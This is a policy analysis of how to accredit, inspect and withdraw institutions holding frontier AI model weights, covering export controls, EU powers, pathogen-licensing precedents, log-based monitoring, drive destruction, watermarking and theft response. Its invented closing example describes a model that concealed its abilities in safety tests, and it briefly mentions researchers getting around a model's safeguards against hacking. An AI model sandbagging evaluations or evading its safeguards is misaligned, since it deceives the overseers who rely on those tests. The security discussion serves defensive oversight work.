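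The standard governs national accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, which examine the laboratories, inspection firms and certifiers that check factories and products. An accreditation body reviews an assessor's procedures and staff, watches the staff at work, and accredits the assessor for a defined scope. It repeats the full examination at least every five years and checks on the assessor in between. It may not sell the services it accredits others to provide, and it must have a procedure for complaints and appeals. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, so that one country can rely on an assessor accredited in another.

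For model weights, the national accreditation body would approve the assessor, the assessor would inspect the recipient, and the regulator would decide whether the recipient may hold the weights. Each assessor's approval would have to be narrow, because a firm that can test radio shielding may know nothing about fine-tuning. The accreditation body might approve that firm to assess the building but not the inventory of modified copies.

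An assessor's staff can verify a great deal by opening racks, reading logs and trying to copy the weights out. But the assessor's only way to compel cooperation or punish a breach is to write a negative report, and it has a commercial reason to please whoever hires it. The regulator should therefore choose the assessor for each visit and pay it from a common fund, to which applicants contribute whether they pass or fail.

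Finding assessors will be difficult because few organisations understand both secret facilities and frontier models, and many of those that do would like the weights themselves. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research and development centres, which work mainly for a government sponsor, and names MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure sites and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Under the proposal, the centres would evaluate models and government agencies would make the final decision, as in FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services. The same division of work would suit the inspection of institutions that receive weights.

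The centres would have a different bias, because they depend on the Defense Department and might hesitate to fail a military laboratory. Lincoln Laboratory, one of the centres, is also a plausible recipient of weights, and a centre that holds weights or hopes to should not inspect its rivals.

California's Assembly Bill 1405 takes a simpler approach to recognising assessors. It provides for a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Such a register shows who is responsible for an audit and makes it harder for a discredited firm to start again under a new name. Enrolment does not prove that an auditor can detect a hidden copy of a model, so a register for weight inspections should list only assessors that an accreditation body has examined. It should also show each assessor's scope, clients and upheld complaints.

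### An international inspectorate

An international inspectorate could reassure governments that do not trust one another's accreditors. None exists for AI models, so member states would have to create one by treaty. It could inspect only the sites they opened to it. It could report breaches to them, but they would have to impose any penalties. Its largest funders would probably have the most influence over where it inspected.

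Its inspectors would also learn how each site protects its weights, including the guards' routine and the limits on outgoing data. A government that fears foreign spies will not want foreign inspectors to study these details.

A more realistic task would be to check the national accreditors, as accreditation bodies already do with one another. British inspectors could accompany an American assessor on a visit to an American site, staying out of the most sensitive rooms, and Americans could do the same in Britain. Each government would then know how strict the other's inspections are. It would still decide on each transfer itself, because automatic recognition would let the most lenient accreditor set the standard for all.

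| Accreditor | What it can verify | What it can compel | How it can punish | Whom it may favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, by contract | The model, the machines and whatever the contract opens to inspection | What the recipient agreed to | Damages; no access to later models | Evaluators with welcome findings |
| National security agency | Defences against states; staff, through intelligence files | Compliance by agencies and contractors that depend on it | Loss of clearances and contracts | Its own operations and partners |
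| Civilian regulator | Whatever its statute and budget allow | Documents, entry and repairs, given a statute | Fines; orders to stop work | The government of the day or the industry |
| Accredited assessor | Technical details on site | Nothing | A bad report | Whoever selects and pays it |
| International inspectorate | Sites that states open to it | What a treaty provides | Reports to member states | Its most powerful members |

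The best arrangement would divide the work among several bodies. A security agency would advise on likely attackers and check the custodians' names. Accredited assessors would inspect the site, and the developer would confirm the model and the machines. A civilian regulator would make the decision and be accountable for it. Under this arrangement, more people would learn about the site's defences and decisions would take longer. These drawbacks are worth accepting because an institution may hold the weights for years, and nobody can reliably recover them from one that should not have had them.

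A regulator would need a statute to enforce this scheme. Until one exists, a developer could contract with the government to transfer weights only to institutions that pass the inspection, but either side could abandon the agreement when it became inconvenient.

### The US control on weights and its repeal

The United States briefly had an export control written for model weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly governed chips. The control, numbered 4E091 in the department's list of controlled items, covered the weights of certain advanced closed models with both civilian and military uses.

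BIS considered who owned a recipient as well as where it was. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, BIS warned American cloud companies about training an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign business and then handing over the weights. BIS saw a danger that the weights would be diverted abroad, even if the handover took place within the United States. An accreditor should likewise ask who controls an institution and who could order its managers to hand over the weights.

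The control had almost no practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). A new rule on remote access to chips formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

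American export law therefore no longer has a separate entry for weights, but BIS can still require a licence for a particular export by sending the company an "is informed" letter. A developer could agree in March to a transfer that needs no licence and receive such a letter in April.

### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, developers could give the government covered models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. The government and the developer would choose those partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure.

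The order also makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These cover much of what an accreditor would examine, but the order does not define them. It also refers only to "access", so a developer could comply by providing an interface without handing over the weights.

The order cannot serve as the basis for compulsory accreditation. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit to develop, release or distribute a model, so a developer has no duty under the order to supply an accredited institution. It also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a rejected institution cannot sue under it.

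The agencies finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework may contain security requirements for partners, but prospective applicants cannot prepare for requirements they have not seen.

### The directive on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. His letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring them to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users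 at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Cyber Security News (2026) attributes the concerns to Amazon executives and NSA reviewers. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a congressional committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the directive and that the law didn't require them to.

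Lutnick eased the restriction on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to resume supplying Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. A source told The Indian Express that the list of approved organisations had more than 100 names, many of them already members of Project Glasswing. Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after he imposed it.

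Lawyers doubted that the directive was lawful. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreigners everywhere. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal of the directive a week later may have left the court with little to decide.

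These doubts are weaker for raw weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user sees only the model's answers, whereas access to the weights is probably a release of the technology itself. A court could therefore find the June directive unlawful and still uphold a similar letter about a weights file.

Recipients of frontier model weights should not rely on the exception in export rules for object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Under that exception, showing object code to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export. The exception could be argued to cover weights, since people cannot read them directly either. But that comparison is untested, and weights are the product a foreign rival would most want.

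### Foreign staff and transfers across borders

If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, even in conversation, American law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose. If BIS restricted a model's weights, a Canadian custodian at an American laboratory might need a licence to open the file, while a colleague with a green card would not.

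An institution could need fewer licences depending on how its staff work with the weights. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A foreign researcher who sends prompts to a model in the weight enclave and sees only its answers is in much the same position as an ordinary user, unlike a custodian who can copy the weights. Researchers who read activations or gradients fall somewhere in between, and an institution should ask BIS about them before they start work.

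American export rules still apply to the weights once they are abroad. If a developer sends a copy of a restricted model to a laboratory in Britain, the delivery is an export. If the laboratory then releases the weights to a French employee, American law may treat this as a re-export to France. Passing the copy to another British institution is an in-country transfer. One accredited site could therefore need several permissions, and a new employee or partner could require another.

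BIS could more simply approve an accredited institution and its vetted staff together, without a separate licence for each person. The exemption of 26 June similarly covered "entities identified in Annex A" and their foreign employees, according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A shared facility's visitors work for other organisations, so its licence would have to cover everyone the facility has vetted, whoever employs them.

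A foreign recipient may also need a licence for its chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian institute could therefore pass a security inspection and still be unable to buy the servers for its enclave.

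The law of the recipient's own country also matters, because a locked enclave cannot protect the weights if that country's intelligence service can secretly order the institution to surrender them. The accreditor should ask for a legal opinion on such powers and a written assurance from the host government. An agreed notice period would not bind the developer's government in an emergency. Foreign staff might have to stop work the same day, so the recipient needs enough other custodians to keep guarding the weights.

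Export law can do little after a leak, though Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that it can still work once weights are public, but only at certain chokepoints.

### The EU's power to examine a model

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. No American agency has such a power under the June order. The Commission may evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole, or to judge whether the developer complies with the Act when the documents are not enough to tell.

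Whether this power extends to the weights is unclear, because Article 92 does not mention them. The article lets the Commission request access through programming interfaces or other suitable technical means, including source code. This wording is open and includes source code, which companies also guard closely, so the Commission could reasonably claim the right to examine a model's internals when an evaluation depends on them.

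The Commission could probably obtain white-box access in a strong case, but its right to take a copy of the weights is much more doubtful. No court appears to have decided the question. EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, so a developer could answer a demand for a copy by offering the same tests on its own servers. The Commission would then have to explain why that offer was not enough, perhaps because it had evidence that the developer had substituted another model.

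If a developer refuses a request from the Commission, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. RUSI contrasts this published basis with the American order, under which the government applies a classified threshold.

The Act would help few applicants obtain weights. The Commission can use Article 92 to conduct its own evaluation, with experts it appoints, but not to supply weights to a university for interpretability research. If the Commission demanded a copy from an American developer, the US government could forbid the export. The developer might then face a fine in Europe for refusing and penalties in the United States for complying. The EU and the United States would have to resolve that conflict before an accreditor could schedule a transfer.

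### The charge of favouritism

Critics of the June 2026 exemption objected to how the government chose the approved organisations. John Coleman, a lawyer at the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, complained that nobody knew how the government had picked them or why it had left out everyone else. Sam Altman supported extensive safety tests but disliked "the government picking the customers". Altman's company has a commercial interest in choosing its own customers, but Coleman's complaint does not depend on any such interest.

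The fear that officials would reward friends and punish opponents has some basis. The Indian Express reports that the government placed Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government later decided which organisations could have Anthropic's strongest model. RUSI notes that being a trusted partner may be commercially valuable, which gives companies a reason to seek officials' favour.

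There is little evidence that politics decided the June list. Many of the approved organisations already belonged to Anthropic's own programme, so officials may have adopted much of the company's selection. That would be less sinister than political selection, but it would still favour institutions that already had a relationship with the developer. Because the criteria are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

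Accreditation for raw weights would make the problem worse, because a strict cap on copies means some qualified institutions must be rejected. If five applicants meet the standard and the cap allows two, an official can favour two of them without breaking any security rule.

### What the government has reason to keep secret

Governments have good reasons for some secrecy. Foreign spies could use a published threshold for dangerous hacking capability to identify which models are most worth stealing. Developers that knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. A description of a site's alarms, guards and network would help an intruder plan a theft. Disclosing intelligence about a custodian might expose the source who supplied it.

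The government could publish its requirements for applicants and withhold the details of how each institution meets them. An attacker learns little from a rule that two people must approve every copy. NIST publishes its catalogue of security controls, and RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft are also public.

Whether to publish the names of recipients is harder to decide, because thieves could use the list to choose targets. An evaluator that publishes research on a model's weights will reveal that it has them, so keeping its name secret protects it only until then. A government laboratory that never publishes has a stronger claim to secrecy. The accreditor could publish the number and types of recipients, name those that publish their work, and give the full list to a legislative committee with the necessary clearance.

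### Criteria, reasons and appeals

Publishing the criteria for accreditation would address much of Coleman's complaint. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST write criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency, and base them on the function an organisation performs. For holders of weights, the criteria should cover the need for a copy, the required security level, staff vetting and independence. They should also include rules for ranking qualified applicants when the cap is full. The accreditor could give priority first to work that no current holder can do, and then to the applicant that exceeds the required security level by more.

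Officials can still write criteria to suit a favoured applicant. Requiring ten years of classified work, for example, would exclude almost every independent evaluator, whatever the quality of its site. The accreditor should therefore publish the criteria in draft, invite objections and explain why each requirement is necessary.

The accreditor should give each applicant a decision by a fixed date, with written reasons. A refusal should give reasons the applicant can answer, such as that the site cannot limit outgoing data or that two custodians failed vetting, rather than just citing "national security". If the reasons are secret, the accreditor could give the applicant a summary and show the rest to a security-cleared lawyer who represents the applicant's interests. Officials outside the accreditor who want to influence a decision should have to do so in writing. The applicant should be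 able to see and answer what they wrote, with any secret parts going to the same lawyer.

An appeal should go to people who took no part in the decision and do not report to those who did. The panel would need members with security clearances and access to technical advice. It should be able to cancel a refusal and order a fresh decision, but not to order delivery of the weights, because delivery is irreversible, whereas a mistaken refusal only delays the work. The accreditor should keep a place under the cap open until the appeal ends. Otherwise, an applicant could win the appeal after another institution has taken the last copy.

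In the United States, an agency could adopt most of these rules voluntarily, but it could also drop them, so a firm right of appeal would need a statute. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of agencies, so an applicant that loses its weights to an export directive has few ways to challenge the directive. Congress could apply the same requirements for reasons and independent appeal when BIS restricts a transfer to an accredited institution. It could let BIS stop the transfer immediately in an emergency but require it to hear the institution's case within, say, 14 days.

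These safeguards would not satisfy someone who thinks the government should never choose who may have a model. That view is more persuasive when applied to ordinary customers than to holders of raw weights, because a theft from one holder could harm people outside the agreement.

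## Granting, checking and withdrawing accreditation

An accreditor with published criteria still needs a procedure for applying them. Much of that procedure already exists, because governments license laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, companies that hold military secrets and researchers who use confidential records. Official reviews have documented how some of these licensing systems failed.

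### Regimes that already license holders

The closest precedent is the Federal Select Agent Program, through which the US health and agriculture departments license laboratories to hold anthrax, Ebola and other dangerous organisms and toxins. An applicant describes its site, the organisms it wants and the work it plans, and lists everyone who would have access. The FBI checks those people's records, and inspectors visit the site before the programme issues a certificate. According to the programme's 2024 annual report, 230 institutions and 8,902 people had approval at the end of that year. Inspectors made 196 visits during the year, and the rules allow them to arrive unannounced. A laboratory also needs permission for each shipment and for certain experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug.

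US companies need a facility clearance before they can handle classified information. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor a company before it can apply. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company's owners, managers and security procedures.

Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 governs research on confidential government records. The UK Statistics Authority accredits the researcher, the project and the computing environment separately. Researchers take a course and pass a test, then analyse the data inside the secure environment, where staff check the results before releasing them. This arrangement would suit visitors to a shared facility for AI testing, who need approval as individuals but never hold a copy of the weights.

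Only two laboratories may keep live smallpox virus. One belongs to the CDC, the US public health agency, and the other is in Russia. The World Health Organization inspects both but can't close either.

| Regime | Holders | Main checks | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens, US | 230 institutions | Inspection before approval; renewal at least every three years; new FBI check of each person every three years | Repair plan, suspension, revocation, fines, referral to the FBI |
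| Facility clearances, US | More than 10,000 sites | Investigation of owners and managers; periodic reviews, usually at most once a year | Loss of clearance and contracts; prison for people who deliberately mishandle secrets |
| Confidential records, UK | Several thousand researchers and a small number of environments | Training and a test; approval of each project; renewal of a researcher's accreditation after five years | Loss of access; up to two years in prison for unlawful disclosure |
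| Smallpox, WHO | Two laboratories | Inspection about every two years | Criticism from WHO and its member states |

Some applicants for pathogen approval wait for years. Of the 15 new applications the US Federal Select Agent Program considered in 2024, 12 dated from earlier years, including two from 2019. It approved seven. Inspection reports are faster. The programme sent 88% of its 164 reports within 30 working days, according to its summary for 2025, and it allows itself only 10 for urgent findings. Nearly all the late reports followed that autumn's government shutdown, which restricted the programme's work for 43 days. An accreditor of weight holders would need funding that continues through a shutdown, because attempts to steal the weights would continue too.

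The programme rarely uses its strongest penalties, and in 2024 it did not suspend or revoke any registrations. A laboratory with serious deficiencies can agree to a repair plan, and one that declines has 30 days to fix the deficiencies. The encyclopaedia entry *Select Agent Program* cites testimony that the health department's inspector general had received 68 cases since 2002 and found violations in 30, but that no federal agency had paid a fine. Losing the model would probably affect a government laboratory more than a fine would, because a fine only moves money between public budgets.

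### The anthrax shipments from Dugway

On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that a sample of supposedly dead anthrax from the US Army contained live spores. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which killed anthrax with radiation and supplied it to laboratories that develop defences against biological weapons. Dugway tested each batch for surviving spores before issuing a "death certificate", and certified 86 batches between 2004 and 2015. When it retested the 33 it still had, 17 contained live spores (U.S. Army, *AR 15-6 Investigation Report*, 2015). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors (*Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, 2018).

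Inspectors had visited Dugway every two to three years without discovering this. Laboratories prepared extensively for announced visits and tended to reduce their work during them. The inspectors read procedures and examined the building, but did not review how the laboratory produced its dead anthrax. Inspectors of a weight enclave should therefore watch staff carry out a transfer and a deletion, as well as read the instructions for both.

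Investigators differed on whether Dugway's staff had followed the rules. The Pentagon's review in July 2015 found that they "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly" and blamed the protocols (Defense One, *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now*, 2015). The Army's investigation in December found that staff had not always followed procedures and that some had manipulated death certificates or produced them carelessly, but it could not establish that these failures had caused the shipments. Either way, an accreditor that relied on the paperwork would have approved the laboratory.

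Officials took months to trace the shipments. In July they knew of 86 outside laboratories that had received them, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, and by December they knew of 194. Dugway kept its registration for three months after the discovery. The CDC suspended it for anthrax on 28 August, after Army investigators found contamination outside the sealed work area, and for all other listed organisms three days later. GAO noted that by March 2018 the Defense Department had carried out 18 of the Army's 35 recommendations but had no way to measure whether they worked. The Army concluded that the shipments had not endangered the public.

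GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reports that nobody knew how often pathogens had been incompletely killed, because laboratories did not have to identify such failures in their incident reports. A GAO report of the same name, published a month earlier, found that the pathogen programme had no consistent written criteria for handling incidents. An accreditor of weight holders should publish such criteria before it approves anyone, so that it can't treat a prestigious institution more gently than an obscure one.

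Inspections of declared sites also miss undeclared ones. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration found smallpox that had been in a refrigerator at the National Institutes of Health since the 1970s, according to National Geographic (2016). More frequent WHO inspections of the two official smallpox laboratories would not have found it.

### RAND's case studies of compliance

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares how US regimes enforce security in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and defence contracting. Too little data on security performance is public to show which regime protects best, but the report identifies several weaknesses that an accreditor could repeat.

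Institutions that assess their own compliance tend to pass. US health organisations at first judged for themselves whether they followed the rules on patient data. When the health department audited a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors also certified their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit found missing protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. Automated checks can also miss problems. Some scanners used to check companies that handle payment cards failed to detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

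Delay creates a security problem too. FedRAMP, the US cloud programme, could not keep up with applications, and some agencies used unauthorised services in the meantime. If an accreditor took four years to decide whether a laboratory could hold a model's weights, the laboratory and the developer might arrange a private transfer instead. The accreditor should therefore set itself deadlines. It would have far fewer holders to check than the office that enforces patient data rules, which covers more than a million organisations and at one point had only 60 investigators.

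A security expert interviewed by Mitch and colleagues warned that organisations under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise. But a security manager at a company with classified work found such rules easier to understand and follow. An accreditor could keep the clear rules and then test an institution's security by having outsiders try to steal something.

Compliance costs fall hardest on small organisations. Firms with fewer than 50 employees reported significant barriers to classified and defence work, and some gave it up. The expense continues after approval, because a holder must keep updating its systems, training its staff and paying for assessments. In pathogen research, uncoordinated inspections by different agencies also raised concerns about discouraging legitimate work, according to a US legal text reproduced by CustomsMobile. One joint inspection on behalf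 of everyone with a right to inspect would spare a holder some of this burden.

Mitch and colleagues also outline a compulsory regime for AI developers. A developer would assess itself and submit a security plan. Officials would review the plan and then inspect the site. The government would run its own break-in tests, and it could order repairs, impose rising penalties or suspend operations. These steps would also suit institutions that receive weights, with further steps added for the end of the project, when the institution has to give up its copy.

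### Why counting copies proves little

Pathogen laboratories keep an inventory, and a discrepancy can be the first sign of a theft. They reported nine losses in 2024. One laboratory recovered the missing material, and the other eight cases involved record-keeping, such as somebody using up a sample without updating the list. Even a complete count does not rule out theft, since a thief can take a trace of bacteria from a vial and grow more. Counting drives reveals almost nothing about whether model weights have been stolen, because a thief can copy the weights and leave every listed drive in its slot.

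Facility clearances have the same weakness. Harold Martin, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, took secret files home for about 20 years before the FBI arrested him in 2016. Investigators seized some 50 terabytes of data. An inventory of the agency's computers would not have revealed that he was copying digital files.

An accreditor of weights also has less room for error than a body overseeing pathogen laboratories, because a leak of weights has no remedy comparable to treating people exposed to a pathogen. Laboratories reported 273 releases of pathogens in 2024, mostly cases in which workers might have breathed in or touched an organism. Doctors could monitor and treat these people, and none fell ill.

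Weights are easier to police than dangerous organisms in one respect, because any copy of a closed model's weights outside a listed site is evidence of a leak. Dangerous organisms also occur in nature, and US laboratories reported finding them in 1,484 samples from patients, animals and elsewhere in 2024.

The accreditor should therefore count events as well as objects. A machine that the holder's administrators can't alter should record every time a program opens the weights, every use of a key and every byte that leaves. Inspectors can compare these records with the research. If a project needed 300 test runs and the log shows 340, the holder has to explain the other 40.

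### From application to full grant

The application should cover the research question, the exact version of the model, the officer responsible and the people who would have access. The accreditor's first two decisions, on need and security level, take little work, and an early refusal saves the applicant from building a site it can't use. Sixty days would be a reasonable limit for both decisions.

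The applicant then supplies its evidence, including network drawings, purchase records for every machine, staff vetting results, draft contracts and proof that it can pay its guards. An assessor should be able to test each claim. For example, an assessor can follow the cables to check that an enclave has only one outgoing connection, but can't check a promise to follow best practice.

During the inspection, assessors should choose whom to interview and which procedures to watch. They might ask a custodian to delete a dummy file, then search the backups for it. They should also talk to cleaners and repair technicians, who often know about doors and cables that the drawings omit.

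The applicant next undergoes an attack exercise, in which it installs a file of random numbers as large as the real weights and an outside team tries to steal it. The team should include programmers and people who can pick locks and deceive staff. It should start with several advantages, such as the site's plans and one employee's password, because the budget for a test is far below that of a real attacker. Eight testers working for six weeks put in 48 person-weeks, while the attackers that RAND's SL4 is meant to stop, 100 specialists working for a year, put in more than 5,000. The exercise can therefore prove that the site has a serious hole, but not that it meets SL4.

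If the applicant passes, it receives a provisional grant for a less sensitive model. An open-weight model of similar size is best, because nothing is lost if it leaks. For about 90 days, staff treat it as secret and do the kind of research they have planned, including making and deleting modified copies. Nobody has much reason to steal this model, so the trial tests habits and records rather than defences. It can show whether researchers begin to bypass the rules once the work becomes tedious.

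The full grant should name one version of the model, the permitted projects, the rooms and machines, the custodians, a limit on outgoing data and an end date. Some of these terms will change. The pathogen programme, for example, approved 960 changes to registrations in 2024, about four per institution. The security chief may sign off small repairs, but the accreditor should require its own prior consent for a new custodian, room or network connection.

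### Checks after the grant

Laboratories tidy up for announced visits. Surprise visits avoid this problem, but they catch only some lapses. Suppose a holder leaves a forbidden connection in place for 60 days and inspectors make two visits a year on random dates. The chance that at least one visit falls within those 60 days is 1 − (305/365)<sup>2</sup>, or about 30%. With six visits a year it is about 66%, and the inspectors still have to notice the connection.

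The accreditor also needs records of what happens between visits. Because a live link to the accreditor's office would breach the air gap, the holder could instead send a small daily summary through a one-way link, within the limit on outgoing data, and keep the full logs on site in sealed storage. If a summary doesn't arrive, an inspector should go to the site that day.

Accreditation could last for 12 months or until the project ends, whichever comes first, and lapse unless the holder applies to renew it. A three-year term would be too long because a frontier model's value to thieves and researchers can change within months. Hurel and colleagues include time-bound access among the established security principles they apply to outside evaluation. At each renewal, the accreditor would ask again whether the work needs a copy of the weights, so even a holder with a perfect security record could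 lose its accreditation once its research is finished.

Published penalties might look like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A late inventory entry, with no unexplained data in the logs | Repair within 30 days |
| A missing safeguard, while others still protect the weights | Stop the affected work until an inspector has checked the repair |
| An unrecorded copy, an altered log or an inspector turned away | Suspend all use the same day |
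| Deliberate concealment or repeated serious failures | Withdraw accreditation |

A suspended institution still has the weights. When the CDC suspended Dugway's registration for anthrax, it ordered the laboratory to store its stocks securely. A suspended holder of weights would have to keep paying for guards and alarms, even if its income from the project had stopped. The accreditor should require each applicant to deposit enough money to guard the site for six months and destroy the equipment.

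### Cutting off keys and destroying media

A laboratory that leaves the pathogen programme must document that it has destroyed its stocks or transferred them to another registered institution. An institution that stops holding model weights can also document that it destroyed them, but this is weaker evidence that no copies remain.

When accreditation is withdrawn, inspectors should first take a sealed copy of the logs, before anyone switches off or destroys a machine, because the logs may be the only evidence of an earlier theft. The developer then stops renewing the keys that let the machines decrypt the weights. Staff shut the machines down, which clears the readable weights from working memory, and destroy the devices that held the keys while an inspector watches. Any surviving encrypted file is then useless unless somebody copied a key.

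Ordinary deletion is not enough, because it usually removes only a file's entry in an index and leaves the contents on the drive until new data replaces them. Overwriting the whole drive works better on magnetic disks than on solid-state drives, which move data between memory cells and keep spare cells that the computer cannot address directly. The safest course is to shred every drive that ever held readable weights, which costs little compared with the value of a frontier model.

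The inspectors should compile their list of drives from suppliers' invoices as well as the holder's inventory, because a dishonest holder could leave a drive off the inventory. They should look for backups, automatic records of crashed programs and checkpoints from fine-tuning. They should pay particular attention to broken drives, which companies often return to the manufacturer under warranty. The accreditor should forbid such returns from the start.

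An inspector who watches a drive go through a shredder can be sure that this drive no longer holds the weights. If equipment is too expensive to shred, the inspector can fill its storage with random data and require the device to return all of it. The device can't do this and still hold the weights unless it has hidden capacity. Neither method rules out a copy on a device the inspector has never seen.

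The Army faced a milder version of this problem with anthrax. Its investigators pointed out that the only way to guarantee that a batch contains no live spores is to test all of it, which uses it up. They knew where the batch was, whereas an inspector confirming that no copy of the weights remains would have to search every storage device in the world.

Records of outgoing data can rule out some of the ways the weights could have left. A model with one trillion parameters would occupy 125 gigabytes at one bit per parameter, and 12.5 gigabytes at the speculative tenth of a bit. If only 3 gigabytes left through the monitored connection during the whole accreditation, no complete copy of either size went out that way. This conclusion depends on the counter being accurate and free from tampering, and it doesn't cover weights carried out on a memory card.

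Each custodian should also sign a statement that they know of no other copy, with a legal penalty for lying. A thief will sign it anyway, but it may prompt an honest employee to mention, for example, a backup that a colleague made during a power failure. In its final certificate, the accreditor should list what it saw staff destroy and state that it found no sign of another copy. It should not certify that the institution no longer has the weights.

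### Tracing a leaked copy

Suppose the watermark in each recipient's copy is a random 64-bit code. If the weights later appear online, an investigator extracts the code from the leaked file and compares it with each recipient's code. Compression or fine-tuning may have damaged the code, so the investigator might accept a match with up to 10 wrong bits. A random code has about a one in 100 million chance of coming that close to a particular recipient's code. With ten recipients, the chance of a false match rises to about one in ten million.

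This calculation covers only coincidence. Two recipients, or a thief who has stolen from both, could compare their copies. If the copies differ only in their watermarks, whoever compares them can find the marks and scramble them. Longer codes can resist a few colluding recipients, but they alter more of the weights. A developer could also leak a marked copy to discredit a recipient that had criticised it. A neutral body could insert the marks and keep the codes secret from the developer to prevent this. The developer's own working copies also need marks. Otherwise, investigators could not distinguish a leak by its employees from a leak of a recipient's copy with its mark removed.

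A watermark identifies the copy but not the person who took it, so investigators would still need access logs to determine whether a custodian, a visitor or an intruder was responsible. They also can't check the watermark until someone obtains the leaked file, and a thief may offer only the model's answers through a website. To help detect this, the developer can train each copy to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, which investigators could then try on suspicious services. Further training may erase the reply, so a service that doesn't give it could still be running a leaked copy.

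### Responding to a suspected theft

The alarm may come from a log that doesn't match the research, a custodian who disappears, or someone opening a decoy file that nobody has a reason to open. The holder should disconnect the outgoing link within minutes and stop all jobs, but leave the machines on so investigators can examine their memory. It should then locate every custodian and call the accreditor within the hour. The developer should stop issuing keys to the site.

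Within a day, the accreditor should warn the developer, the responsible government agency and all other holders of the model. Holders with the same equipment should stop work until they have checked it for the same flaw. Tracing Dugway's shipments took months even though the laboratory knew it had sent each one. Stolen weights would be harder to trace because a thief keeps no delivery records.

Investigators then calculate the most data that could have left and compare it with the size of the smallest usable copy of the weights. If they can't rule out a theft within, say, three days, the government should act as if one has happened, so that the developer and others can prepare for the model's misuse. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer could run its own copy on widely used programs and report any flaws to the programs' makers before a thief exploits them. If the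 model helps with biological weapons, the government could ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more strictly.

US laboratories must report the loss of a pathogen immediately, even if they later recover it. Most of these reports turn out to be clerical errors, and institutions holding weights would raise false alarms too. The accreditor should penalise late reports but never early ones made in good faith. If raising an alarm leads to a month of paperwork, other custodians will delay reporting to see whether the problem goes away.

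### One university's application

The institutions, people and figures in this example are invented. Eastmoor University runs a secure laboratory on a guarded site away from its campus. A small AI company is closing down and will switch off its servers. Its last model, with 600 billion parameters, sometimes concealed its abilities in safety tests, and researchers at several universities want to find out why. Eastmoor asks to hold one copy of the weights for all of them.

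| Month | Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Application | List of planned operations; the company's notice of closure; refusals from two other possible hosts | The work needs a copy; security level SL3 |
| 3–5 | Review of evidence | Network drawings, invoices, vetting of six custodians, funding for guards | Accepted after one custodian supplies missing records |
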